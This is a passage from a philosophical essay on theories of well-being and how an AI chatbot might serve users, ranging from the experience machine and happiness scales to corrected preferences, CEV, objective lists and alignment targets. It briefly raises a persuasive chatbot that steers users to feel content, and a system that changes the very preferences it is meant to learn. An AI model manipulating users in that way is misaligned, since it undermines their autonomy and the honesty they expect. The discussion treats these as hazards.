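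A defender could reply that people cannot form such judgements at will. Someone in a miserable job can say that their life is perfect, but that won't make them believe it. This seems right, and it makes Plant's shortcut much harder to take. It doesn't remove the objection, though, because a person might come to believe it in some other way. Plant notes that a government that accepted the theory could stop trying to make people richer and simply encourage them to think better of their lives. A persuasive chatbot could do the same for each of its users. Sumner could call this manipulation if the chatbot lied, but it is less clear what he could say if it used only true statements and gentle encouragement. (Whether contentment counts when hardship has lowered people's standards is a related problem with a literature of its own.)

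Plant's other objection is that dogs and some people with cognitive disabilities can't judge their lives as a whole. If welfare consists in such judgements, nothing can be good or bad for them, so setting fire to a dog does not make it worse off. One reply is that welfare consists in pleasure for dogs and in satisfaction for people. But if pleasure is good in itself for a dog, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also be good for the dog's owner. Another reply is that a dog's welfare depends on how it would judge its life if it could. Plant answers that an animal able to do that would be a very different creature, and would be judging its own life rather than the dog's.

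The case of the dog is the harder of the two to answer. It is a strong objection to the claim that welfare just is satisfaction, but not to asking people how satisfied they are. Plant himself thinks the answers are useful evidence, because they are cheap to collect and each person applies their own standards.

### The experience machine

The best-known objection to hedonism comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who described it in 1974 and again in 1989. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves them back. They could plug in for life and wouldn't remember having done so. The machines would be open to everyone and need no human operators, so nobody would have to stay behind to help others. If only feelings mattered, people would be better off plugged in, but most say they would refuse. Nozick concluded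 that people care about actually doing things and about living in contact with reality.

The objection also applies to some life-satisfaction theories, since the machine could just as easily make people judge their lives to be perfect. As *The Elements of Well-Being* puts it, a person can feel satisfied with their life while deluded about nearly everything except whether they feel satisfied. Sumner's theory avoids the objection because it requires satisfaction to be informed.

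Felipe De Brigard reversed the story to test whether people were refusing the machine or refusing change. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a stranger tells a person that their whole life so far has been a computer program because of a mistake, and asks if they want to leave. Among participants told nothing about their real lives, only 54% chose reality. The share was 13% among those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 50% among those told they were really millionaires in Monaco. De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are.

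The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* uses the 13% figure as evidence of that bias. But the figure comes from only 24 participants, who were given the prison version, in which staying has obvious attractions. The other two versions are better evidence, though even there a wish to stay might be reasonable. According to *Experience machine experiments*, Basil Smith has argued that people may want to keep their existing relationships, and that this can be a sensible choice for their own good.

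Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, ran more careful tests on students. Only 16% of those who read Nozick's story said they would plug in. About a third of those who refused gave reasons that the story rules out, such as a worry that the machine might break down. Weijers then rewrote the story in stages. Removing such distractions raised the share in favour of the machine by about 16 percentage points, and asking about a stranger instead of the reader added about 12. In the last version, the stranger has already spent half his life in a machine, so neither option is the status quo. This added about 12 more, bringing the share to about 55%. Status quo bias therefore seems to explain some of the resistance to the machine, but less than the other two factors combined.

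Boris's life in the machine was also far more enjoyable than his real one. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that people could choose the machine for him and still think contact with reality is good in itself, if they think pleasure matters more. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people which was better for Boris, and 73 chose reality.

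The questionnaire did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a serious mistake. Rowland replies that participants had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A bigger problem is that both lives contained equal pleasure, so participants gave up none by choosing reality. Even someone nearly certain that only pleasure matters should choose reality in that case, because they might be wrong. The result shows that nearly everyone prefers reality when the pleasure is equal, but not how much they would give up for it.

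Together, the experiments support a weaker conclusion than Nozick's. Most people seem to think that contact with reality is worth something, and about half would let Boris give it up for a much more enjoyable life. Hedonists can try to explain away the belief that contact with reality matters. People who aim only at pleasure tend to get less of it, since they can't lose themselves in a game or a book, so believing that other things matter too may make people happier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the hedonist's strongest reply. It explains how people might come to hold the belief if it were false, but gives no reason to think it is false.

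### What faces show

Hibbard wanted his machines to learn happiness from faces and voices, which would avoid questionnaires. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on how often people who feel an emotion make the expected face, how often people make that face without feeling the emotion, and whether the answers hold across cultures and situations. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But people often feel angry without scowling, and they also scowl when concentrating or when they have a stomach ache. Barrett and colleagues concluded that nobody can confidently infer what a person feels from facial movements alone.

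Smiling depends heavily on company. In a 1979 observational study, Robert Kraut and Robert Johnston found that bowlers seldom smiled while facing the pins after a good throw, but often smiled when they turned to their friends.

The strongest later evidence for the other side is *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021). The researchers used a neural network to find 16 kinds of expression in six million videos from 144 countries, and compared these with what was happening in each video, such as a wedding or a sporting event. About 70% of the links between expressions and situations were the same across twelve regions of the world. Barrett objected in a commentary that English speakers in India had labelled the faces used to train the network, so it had learned their interpretations of faces. The researchers also did not ask anyone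 in the videos how they felt, and a miserable guest can still smile at a wedding. The study is good evidence that people around the world make similar faces on similar occasions, but not that those faces show how they feel.

A person's smile may show enjoyment or only politeness, so a machine that maximises smiles has an unreliable target even if it never manufactures tiny smiling mannequins.

### Adding up the answers

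A developer who wants to know which of two chatbots makes its users happier has to compare average happiness. Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that people's answers, even if honest, usually don't contain enough information for that comparison.

Suppose people can describe their happiness as low, middle or high. In group A, half say "low" and half say "high". In group B, 90% say "middle" and 10% say "high". If the answers count as 0, 1 and 2, group A averages 1.0 and group B averages 1.1, so B is happier. If they count as 0, 1 and 5, A averages 2.5 and B only 1.4, so A is happier. Both scorings fit the answers, because "high" means more than "middle" but not by any particular amount. With "low" at 0 and "middle" at 1, A is ahead whenever "high" is worth more than 2.25.

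Bond and Lang point out that people who give the same answer can differ in how happy they are. Those who say "high" in one group might be ecstatic, while those in the other are only fairly cheerful. This is a problem even when one group has fewer people at the bottom and more at the top, and so comes out happier however the answers are scored. Bond and Lang examined nine well-known findings about happiness, including its relation to age, marriage and disability, and showed that none of them follows from the answers without further assumptions about how happiness is distributed.

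The argument is mathematically correct, so the replies concern which assumptions are reasonable. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used about 700,000 survey responses from Germany, Britain and Australia to see what people did after answering. The less satisfied people were with a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave it. Each step down the scale went with a fairly similar increase in the chance of leaving, and a single number rating a person's feelings predicted these actions better than a set of economic and social facts about that person.

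This is strong evidence that the ratings carry information about how people feel, but weaker evidence that the steps on the scale are equal. The results would look just as regular if each step down the scale meant a larger drop in feeling than the last, but each further drop in feeling had less effect on people's decisions to leave. Oswald had tested whether people space their answers evenly more directly in 2008, by asking them to rate how tall they were and comparing the answers with their actual height. The relation was close to a straight line, which suggests that people do so when they can, though height is much easier to judge than happiness.

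Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, used response times to get some information about how strongly people feel, even among those who choose the same answer. People answer more quickly when they are clearly happy than when they are unsure whether "happy" is the right word. In their online survey, the response times contradicted the usual statistical assumptions in some cases but supported the general direction of the usual results.

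People may also use the scale differently, so that one person's 7 is another's 9. In a companion study from 2023, Benjamin and his co-authors asked about 3,350 online workers questions on which everyone should agree, and found large differences in how people used the same scale. These differences were correlated with characteristics such as age, and correcting for them changed some results. A developer can largely avoid this problem by assigning users to two chatbots at random, since each group will then contain about the same mix of generous and grudging raters. Random assignment doesn't correct for uneven steps, so the developer would still have to check whether a different chatbot wins when "high" is worth 5 instead of 2.

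### The quarrel, by feelings

A hedonist would judge the two replies to the person who has quarrelled with a friend by how they affect people's feelings over time, not only tonight. Suppose the flattering reply makes the person feel 3 points better than they otherwise would for two hours, and the frank reply makes them feel 2 points worse for the same time. The flattering reply is then ahead by 10 point-hours. If the frank reply leads to an apology that saves the friendship, and seeing the friend adds 2 points for one hour each week, the frank reply makes up the difference in five weeks. If apologies work only half the time, its expected benefit takes ten weeks to do so. If the friend is poor company, the frank reply may never make up the difference, and a hedonist should then prefer the flattering one, as long as it does no other harm to the friend or anyone else.

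For Sumner, the asker's satisfaction counts only if it would last once they knew the truth. It would not count if they felt content with their life because a chatbot said they had done nothing wrong, but would feel ashamed on hearing the friend's side. Someone who heard the frank reply, thought about it and was still content to let the friendship go would be doing well on his view, though both people might give the same answer to a survey.

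## The case for correcting preferences before following them

Sumner counted a person's satisfaction only if they would still be satisfied after learning the truth. Many desire theorists put a similar condition on wants. People sometimes want things because they are ignorant, hurried or upset, or because they have reasoned badly. These theorists hold that what is good for people is what they would want without those influences. A want corrected in this way is called an idealised preference.

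Versions of the idea are more than a century old. Mill argued that some pleasures are higher than others by appealing to "competent judges" who had experienced both kinds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Sidgwick considered the view that a person's good is what they would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having it, though Heathwood notes that he did not accept it in the end. The idea appeals to people who admit that choices can be mistaken but don't want anyone else's values to decide which ones are.

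### What each version removes

In his chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), Harsanyi made a person's own "true" preferences the final test of their good. These are the preferences the person would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning possible and a state of mind suited to rational choice. He distinguished them from "manifest" preferences, which show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. Harsanyi saw no conflict with autonomy, because he thought that when we say someone wants what is bad for them, we can only mean that the want conflicts with their own deeper preferences.

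Harsanyi also excluded true preferences that came from sadism, envy, resentment or malice when adding up everyone's preferences to decide what is best for society. A sadist may still want to hurt people after learning every fact and reasoning perfectly. Harsanyi argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another. This rule concerns which wants deserve other people's help, and it leaves open whether the sadist benefits from getting his way. It also needs a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable wants, which facts and logic don't supply. Harsanyi mentioned an earlier attempt by the German philosopher Leonard Nelson to separate legitimate from illegitimate interests, and regretted that Nelson had offered no clear criterion.

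In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it survives "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. A man who has feared all dogs since one bit him in childhood might lose the fear by dwelling on how rarely dogs bite. Brandt ruled out rewards, punishments, loaded language and appeals to anyone's prestige, so that only the facts could change the person's mind. He accepted that some strange desires would survive. John Rawls had imagined a gifted man whose only aim is to count blades of grass. Heathwood finds it hard to see why full information must rid such a man of this desire, and mentions a suspicion that people who expect it to are unconsciously removing desires for things they consider worthless. If so, they are relying on a standard of what is good that doesn't come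 from anyone's desires.

James Griffin noticed a different problem. He might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but giving it to him now would not benefit him, because he has not yet acquired the taste. Railton's version avoids this by treating the informed person as an advisor. On his view, what is good for someone is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want their actual, uninformed self to want. An informed Griffin could therefore love caviar and still advise the actual Griffin to eat something else. In Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986), a traveller called Lonnie feels wretched and longs for a glass of milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk is hard to digest. An informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids instead.

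### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the best-known version of this argument for AI. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfil his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and proposes that a superintelligent machine work out humankind's volition and act on it.

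The machine would use knowledge of people's minds to predict what they would want if they changed in several ways. If they knew more, they would not make Fred's mistake about the box. If they thought faster, they would notice better ways to get what they want. Yudkowsky also includes what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that nobody should kill out of hatred, and hopes to become someone who hates no one. With the hatred reduced, Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of his volition. Harsanyi excludes malice by a general rule, whereas Yudkowsky's method removes Fred's hatred because Fred himself wants to be rid of it, and so might not remove the hatred of a man who was content with it.

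Yudkowsky then supposes that people had "grown up farther together", since they would influence one another as they learned. The machine would act where their extrapolated wishes agree. Strong and settled wishes count for more, so a clear, strong preference held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak, confused one held by 60%.

He names three things that should make the machine cautious. "Spread" is uncertainty about what a person would come to want. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone will want a banana only if they don't get one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would accept the news about box B at once, but he might not understand the wishes of a far wiser Fred. Distance and spread should weaken a "do this" faster than a "don't do that". If far wiser versions of us would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we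 can't follow, the machine shouldn't make us eat it, though it might stop anyone from destroying the supply. If people's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

These limits guard against bad extrapolation but don't specify how to extrapolate. Yudkowsky leaves that to what he calls "something complicated", and the philosophical objections to idealised preferences are mostly about whether anything could do it.

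### Can an advisor know enough?

David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) questions whether one mind could hold the information the theory requires. To identify the best life for someone, the advisor has to know what each possible life would be like from the inside. Descriptions aren't enough, because people can know what some experiences are like only by having them. The advisor might instead live through the lives one after another, including that of an Amish farmer who has never known any other life. But an advisor who remembers a career in a city can't experience the farmer's life as the farmer does, because not knowing the alternatives is part of what that life is like.

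Sobel also considers an advisor who forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. This advisor would understand each life accurately while living it. But afterwards it would remember a vast number of lives, each with its own view of what matters, and it is unclear which point of view it should use to compare them. A person might not be able to take in so many memories and stay sane.

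Defenders of correcting preferences can require less than full information. Fred's advisor needs only one fact, and Lonnie's needs to know only a little medicine. Sobel's argument is a serious problem for anyone who defines welfare by full information, but it hardly affects the case for correcting a particular mistake. It matters more for decisions such as whether to have a child or join a religious order, where people most want advice and no description can replace having lived both ways.

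The order in which a person learns even a few facts can affect what she wants. Imagine a woman deciding whether to move abroad. If she first pictures the lonely winter after her arrival, she may turn against the move before she gets to the friendships that come later. If she pictures the friendships first, she may think the winter worth enduring. She ends up knowing the same facts either way. Vivid facts also change people's feelings, and logic doesn't determine how strong those feelings should be. That is a reply to the objection that she must have reasoned badly in one case, since a rational person gives the same facts the same weight. It seems better to count only the wants she would have whichever order she learned the facts in, and to accept that the theory may not settle whether she should move. Yudkowsky allows for something similar. He expects that different possible futures of Fred,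 each well educated, would design different AIs, and he wants the machine to leave such options open.

### Why should the advisor's wants count?

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) argues that a person cannot take in all this information and stay otherwise unchanged. To appreciate a life of prayer or combat, the advisor needs the sensibilities of people who live that way, and so has to become a different sort of person. An advisor who has taken on all these perspectives may have no coherent character left. Even if the advisor's character is still coherent, the original person can reasonably ask why such a stranger's wants should have any authority over them.

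Correcting preferences is especially awkward for desire theorists, because one of their main arguments was that nothing can benefit a person unless it would appeal to that person in some way. The more the theorists alter the person before asking what appeals, the weaker that argument becomes.

The advisor might not be friendly. Heathwood imagines one who despises his ignorant former self and thinks that if he were ever that uncultivated, somebody should shoot him. Richard Arneson suggested stipulating that the advisor aims only at the person's well-being. Heathwood objects that this makes the account circular, because it defines what is good for someone as whatever an advisor who wants what is good for them would want for them.

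Rosati offered a partial remedy in 1996, proposing that an advisor's wants bear on a person's good only if the person would care about those wants when thinking in ordinary good conditions, awake, calm and sober. The thirsty woman with the poisoned glass would defer to a version of herself who knew about the poison, but she might not defer to one who had lived ten thousand lives. This test gives people some control over how far their preferences are corrected, but it also means that two people with the same mistaken want may be due different amounts of correction.

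Another way to avoid this problem is to treat the corrected preference only as evidence of welfare, as Hausman and McPherson treat ordinary preferences. The scornful advisor's preferences are then just unreliable evidence. But on this view corrected preferences no longer explain what welfare is, and someone has to judge when they are reliable.

### When the frame decides

Economists took up the idea of correcting preferences when experiments showed that seemingly irrelevant details change people's choices. In *Nudge* (2008), Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler proposed steering people towards choices that make them better off as judged by themselves. That judgement is supposed to be the one people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

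In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) developed a method that ranks options using people's choices, without anyone having to say what their underlying aims are. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is an "ancillary condition". An ancillary condition is a feature that may affect the choice but that the planner treats as irrelevant to welfare, such as the wording, the time of choosing or the default option. Roughly, x counts as better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary condition. If the person picks x under one condition and y under another, the method leaves the two unranked. The planner may first discard choices made under conditions that confuse or manipulate the person, which can make the remaining choices consistent.

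A 1990 experiment shows how much depends on what the planner discards. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it back. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups would go home with either a mug or cash, but the median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12.

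Suppose a student called Maya would sell a mug she owns for no less than $7.12, but would choose a mug over money only if the sum were below $3.12. Offered $5, she keeps the mug if she already owns it and takes the money if she is choosing between the two. Bernheim and Rangel's method ranks the mug above any sum below $3.12 and below any sum above $7.12. It does not rank the mug against sums between those figures, so it cannot determine whether Maya is better off with the mug or with $5.

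To get an answer, the planner has to drop one of the frames. Perhaps Maya clings to the mug because people feel losses more sharply than equal gains, in which case $3.12 is the better guide. Perhaps choosers underrate a mug they haven't yet owned, in which case $7.12 is. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that even if the gap is irrational, this doesn't show which figure is wrong. They describe a method by Han Bleichrodt and two colleagues for deciding, which estimates how much extra weight a person gives to losses and then removes it. Applied to Maya in the simplest way, the method gives losing the mug 7.12/3.12, or about 2.3, times the weight of gaining it. Setting that number to 1 values the mug at $3.12, which implies that she should take the $5. But the assumption that 1 is the correct weight comes from a theory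 of rational choice, not from Maya.

If two companies sell identical electricity and a customer picks the more expensive tariff because the price list is confusing, hardly anyone will object to calling the choice a mistake, and Infante and colleagues don't object either. Price provides an independent ranking to check that choice against, but there is no similar ranking for a choice between a mug and $5, or between a cake and an apple.

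### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues think that most attempts to correct preferences assume a perfectly rational chooser inside each person, with complete and consistent preferences, whose decisions are distorted by a faulty psychological shell. They find no psychological theory that supports this assumption. Psychologists have to explain consistent choices by mental processes, just as they explain inconsistent ones, so experimenters did not discover a flawless reasoner underneath by cataloguing people's errors.

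They test this view with the example of Joe, who picks whichever of cream cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner is Joe with unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control, but the same feelings. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what the fruit would do for his health. If these facts don't settle which is better overall, he may still feel drawn to the one displayed more prominently, and taking it would not be a reasoning error. Removing every error from Joe therefore need not produce a fixed preference. If SuperReasoner forced himself to form one for the sake of consistency, it would be arbitrary, and it would make little sense to call it Joe's.

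Hausman replied that correcting preferences doesn't require assuming an inner agent. Suppose a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it and regrets each binge afterwards. We can tell from her other attitudes that she would choose fruit over cake if she were thinking clearly, without supposing that a hidden reasoner formed that preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged in their answer, *‘On the Econ within’*, that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they had criticised.

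One can build on his reply by defining a person's corrected preference as the one they would have after the smallest revision that makes their attitudes consistent. For the woman with the sugar binges, the smallest revision is probably to drop the intention to eat cake. But she could also become consistent by caring less about her health, and somebody has to explain why that is a bigger change. For Joe, there may be two equally small revisions, one favouring cake and the other fruit. Bernheim and Rangel are harder to accuse of inventing an inner agent, because they work directly from choices and accept gaps in the ranking. But they still have to make this kind of judgement when they decide which choices to discard.

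The objection therefore refutes the claim that there is a correct choice behind every inconsistent one. It does not rule out correcting a choice when the person's own beliefs and aims show what went wrong, as they do for Fred and Lonnie.

### Estimating the correction without supplying the answer

An AI system that follows corrected preferences has to estimate them, because nobody can observe the person who would hold them. Developers may easily be tempted to use their own opinions instead. Yudkowsky insists in *What I Think, If Not Why* that the builders of a safe AI should not directly impress their personal values on it, and adds that some of his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better acting on his behalf.

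In the earlier example, 73 of the 100 judges preferred the flattering reply. If a developer treats a liking for flattery as an error and discards every verdict that shows it, the remaining 27 verdicts all favour the frank reply, but only because of the developer's rule. A fairer rule would identify errors without looking at which reply won. For instance, it could exclude verdicts from judges who had not read the friend's side of the story, whichever reply they chose. The flattering reply might still win, and a developer who won't accept that result isn't estimating anyone's preference. Even this rule depends on a judgement that the friend's side is relevant, but people can inspect and dispute that judgement.

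The estimate also needs to be checked with the person. Yudkowsky thinks a friend should not go beyond what the other person would readily agree to, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". A chatbot can apply the same standard by giving the user the missing fact and seeing whether they change their mind. Ratings given later, with hindsight, may be another check. Agreement is weaker evidence if the system is good at persuasion, because the system may have changed the preference it was supposed to discover. Brandt's ban on prestige and loaded language would be a sensible rule for how the chatbot explains the missing fact.

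When the corrected preference depends on how the choice is framed, the system can ask Maya what she wants. But she will answer differently if it asks what she would sell the mug for than if it asks whether she would rather have a mug or $5. The system could ask both questions and show her that her answers conflict. She might then settle on one, but that would be a new decision and wouldn't prove what she had wanted all along.

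### The quarrel, corrected

Suppose the person who asked a chatbot about the quarrel has slept, calmed down and heard why the friend pulled out. It is more useful to ask, as Railton does, what this corrected asker would want their angry self to read that evening than which reply they would enjoy reading now, since they no longer need one. If the friend had cancelled because her father was ill, they would surely choose the frank reply, and might want it to begin by advising the asker to send nothing until morning. If she had cancelled for a better offer for the third time, they might want some comfort and no talk of an apology.

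If the asker mainly wants the friend to suffer for what she did, Harsanyi would give that wish no weight, even if the asker still held it after learning all the facts and getting a night's sleep. Bernheim and Rangel's method can't rank the two replies for an asker who prefers flattery at night and frankness the next day, unless anger is a reason to discard the night's choice. Anger is a fair reason, provided the developer would also discard a choice made in anger that favoured the frank reply.

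Given what the chatbot knows, correcting the asker's preferences favours the frank reply, but this is only a guess about what the asker would prefer if they had heard something they haven't. The chatbot can improve the guess by asking why the friend cancelled. If the asker doesn't know, it can suggest finding out before deciding who was in the right.

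## The case that some things are good for people whatever they want

Rawls's gifted man might go on counting blades of grass even after correcting every mistake of fact and reasoning. Objective-list theorists say he is missing things that would be good for him, such as friendship and knowledge, though he wants neither.

In *The Desirability of the Good* (*Journal of the American Philosophical Association*, 2025), Reichlin argues that six goods make a person's life better whatever their attitude to them: friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health. He doesn't rank the six or think that everyone needs a lot of each, so a solitary scholar and a sociable builder can both live well.

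The best argument for such a list is that it explains why some contented lives seem to go badly. Imagine a widower who thinks his children visit him out of love. They dislike him and want his money, but they hide it well and he dies happy. Now imagine a woman whose parents kept her away from school and other children. She grew up content with a narrow routine and wants nothing else. Both lives seem to have gone badly, and an objective-list theorist can explain this by saying that he lacked his children's affection and she lacked knowledge and friendship.

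Desire theory and hedonism each explain one of these cases more easily than the other. A desire theorist can say that the widower wanted love and didn't get it, but the woman got everything she wanted. A hedonist can say that the woman would have enjoyed her life more with friends and books, but the widower enjoyed his. If friends and books would have made the woman no happier, it is less obvious that she missed out, and Heathwood's view that friendship does nothing for a person with no interest in it becomes more tempting. The argument is therefore stronger against hedonism than against desire theory.

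### Which goods belong on the list

Critics say the lists look arbitrary because they include several goods with no explanation of what those goods have in common. The philosopher Guy Fletcher replies that "all explanation stops somewhere". Hedonists also have little to say about why pleasure is good.

Reichlin tries to explain this. He thinks everything on the list is "desirable", meaning that people have reason to want it. He proposes five tests, and a thing is desirable if and only if it passes all of them. Most people want the thing most of the time. Most of those who get it welcome it, even if they didn't want it before. The satisfaction lasts. People who have it without noticing its benefits can come to appreciate them. People miss it badly when they lose it.

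Friendship passes the test because many shy people who never wanted friends find, once somebody persuades them to try, that friends make their lives better. Health passes too, although healthy people rarely think about it until they fall ill. Revenge fails because the satisfaction soon fades. Reichlin suspects that pleasure fails for the same reason, though some other theorists include it on their lists. Excluding pleasure is hard to accept, because an hour of agony seems bad for a person even if it does no lasting damage to their health, friendships or anything else on the list.

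The tests may also be too easy to pass. Most people want money, welcome it when they get it, stay glad of it and miss it when it is gone, yet money is useful rather than good in itself. Reichlin relies on the tests to show that health is good in itself and not merely useful, but they can't show this if money also passes them.

On his account, something is good for people because it suits human beings, who are sociable, intelligent and able to make their own decisions. People's wants and satisfactions are only evidence that it is good. His position is close to perfectionism, the view that a good life consists in developing characteristic human capacities, though he denies that there is a single ideal life. He also points out that the lists overlap more than critics suggest. Friendship, knowledge and achievement appear on all of them, and autonomy and aesthetic experience on nearly all, while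 theorists still argue about religion, play and virtue.

### Goods that leave a person cold

Railton's claim that nothing benefits a person unless it would appeal to them is a serious objection to any such list. Reichlin replies that most people come to value these goods once they have experienced them. He admits that some reasonable people never will, but holds that the goods are valuable anyway. His reply therefore limits Railton's objection to fewer people, but doesn't explain how the goods could benefit them. If 1% of an AI system's 100 million users were like this, the system would be promoting goods that a million people would never come to value.

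Hybrid theories try to meet the objection by holding that something benefits a person only if it is really good and the person also enjoys or endorses it. On such a theory, the widower doesn't benefit, because the affection he enjoyed wasn't real, and neither does a man who has devoted children but gets nothing from their company. The theory can therefore explain why people refuse Nozick's experience machine, and it is also consistent with Railton's point.

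The philosopher Richard Arneson objects with the case of Samantha, who loves someone and is loved back but has no positive attitude towards this. He thinks the love is good for her anyway. Reichlin doubts that the case is possible, because a woman who didn't endorse the relationship at all wouldn't really love the other person. That seems right about love, which consists partly of attitudes. But the same reply doesn't work for knowledge, since a student can learn chemistry thoroughly and be bored by all of it.

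The woman with the narrow routine is a bigger problem for hybrid theories. If she would not enjoy school and friends, these theories imply that they would do her no good, and so can't explain her case in the way that made the list attractive. A hybrid theorist can answer that she would probably come to enjoy them and would then benefit. This is plausible, but it gives anyone who wants to improve her life a reason to try to change her attitudes as well as her opportunities.

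### What people are able to do and be

A list of goods gives power to whoever writes it, especially if a government or a company acts on it. An objective-list theorist can accept Mill's argument against overriding people's choices and add that autonomy is on the list. But without a ranking, anyone who used a list such as Reichlin's to choose between two policies would still have to decide how much health to give up for how much knowledge.

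Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which focuses on what people are able to do and be. Being well nourished and taking part in community life are "functionings", and a person's real opportunities to achieve them are "capabilities". Someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could have eaten. A government that follows this approach tries to ensure that everyone can eat but lets people choose to fast. It would also consider what the woman with the narrow routine could have done, not only whether she is satisfied.

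Nussbaum has drawn up a list of central capabilities, while Sen prefers to leave the list to public discussion. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that measures of this kind have won some agreement across cultures. Capabilities also appear in AI research. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, describe a formal account by Alex London and Hoda Heidari, who define well-being by capabilities and functionings to distinguish trivial help from help with a person's life plans.

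A capability is an opportunity, so a person can have one for years without benefiting from it. This makes the capability approach better suited to deciding what institutions should provide than to judging how well someone's life has gone.

### What an AI system could follow

Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, distinguishes six things that developers could align an AI system with.

| Target | What the system does | A difficulty |
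|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person literally asks | King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and got it |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means | People can intend something harmful or misinformed |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | People choose things that harm them, and some want to control or hurt others |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want to harm themselves or others |
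| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | Stealing can be in someone's interest |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

An objective-list theorist would choose people's interests as the target. Gabriel sees much merit in this, because most people accept that goods like health, security, education and relationships are part of a good life. A system that served people's interests would not help them harm themselves. He still thinks the target is incomplete, since developers would have to decide how to balance one person's interests against another's, and whether to count future people and animals. It could also be in a society's interest to punish an innocent scapegoat to prevent violence, which would be wrong.

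Gabriel therefore prefers values as the target, because they can combine respect for a person's directions with limits on what the system may do. The system would follow people's beliefs about value, so developers wouldn't first have to prove that objective values exist. But it could also follow a community's mistaken beliefs about what is good. Gabriel thinks the main task is to find a fair way of choosing principles when people reasonably disagree, rather than to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines.

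### Who decides what replaces preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a broader attack on what they call the "preferentist" approach to AI, which they break down into four theses:

1. People behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, can represent those preferences.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and AI systems should do so too.
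3. A system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. A system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the first thesis, arguing that people often can't put their values on a single scale. The second gives no guidance about which preferences are acceptable, since a cruel person can maximise expected utility as well as a kind one. The third is unclear when a person's preferences change over time or between situations. The fourth requires comparisons between people that utility theory can't justify by itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that maximising a score can work well for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to weigh quality against cost.

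Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with norms suited to a system's social role. A general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. It doesn't assume that it knows what the person wants, and it helps them understand a hard choice without pretending that one option is clearly best. It also considers other people, so if a user wants to hurt someone out of anger, it might try to dissuade them, and it might refuse if asked to carry out the harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers already do something like this when they ask annotators which answer is more helpful or truthful, rather than which one they would enjoy.

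Everyone with a stake in a system would negotiate its norms. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. A simple count of preferences would favour the chatbot, but a negotiation could give the copyright holders a veto.

*Full-Stack Alignment* extends the criticism to the companies and markets around an AI system. A platform measures a user's wish for connection by counting daily users, and its investors then measure it by quarterly revenue. Edelman and colleagues want to replace preferences with "thick models of value", which are structured descriptions of what people care about and why. A preference ranking can show that someone puts work before their family, but not whether they do so from ambition or social pressure. They also think plain text is inadequate for describing values, because a chatbot told only to "be helpful" could either give a student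 the answers to a take-home exam or refuse so that the student learns.

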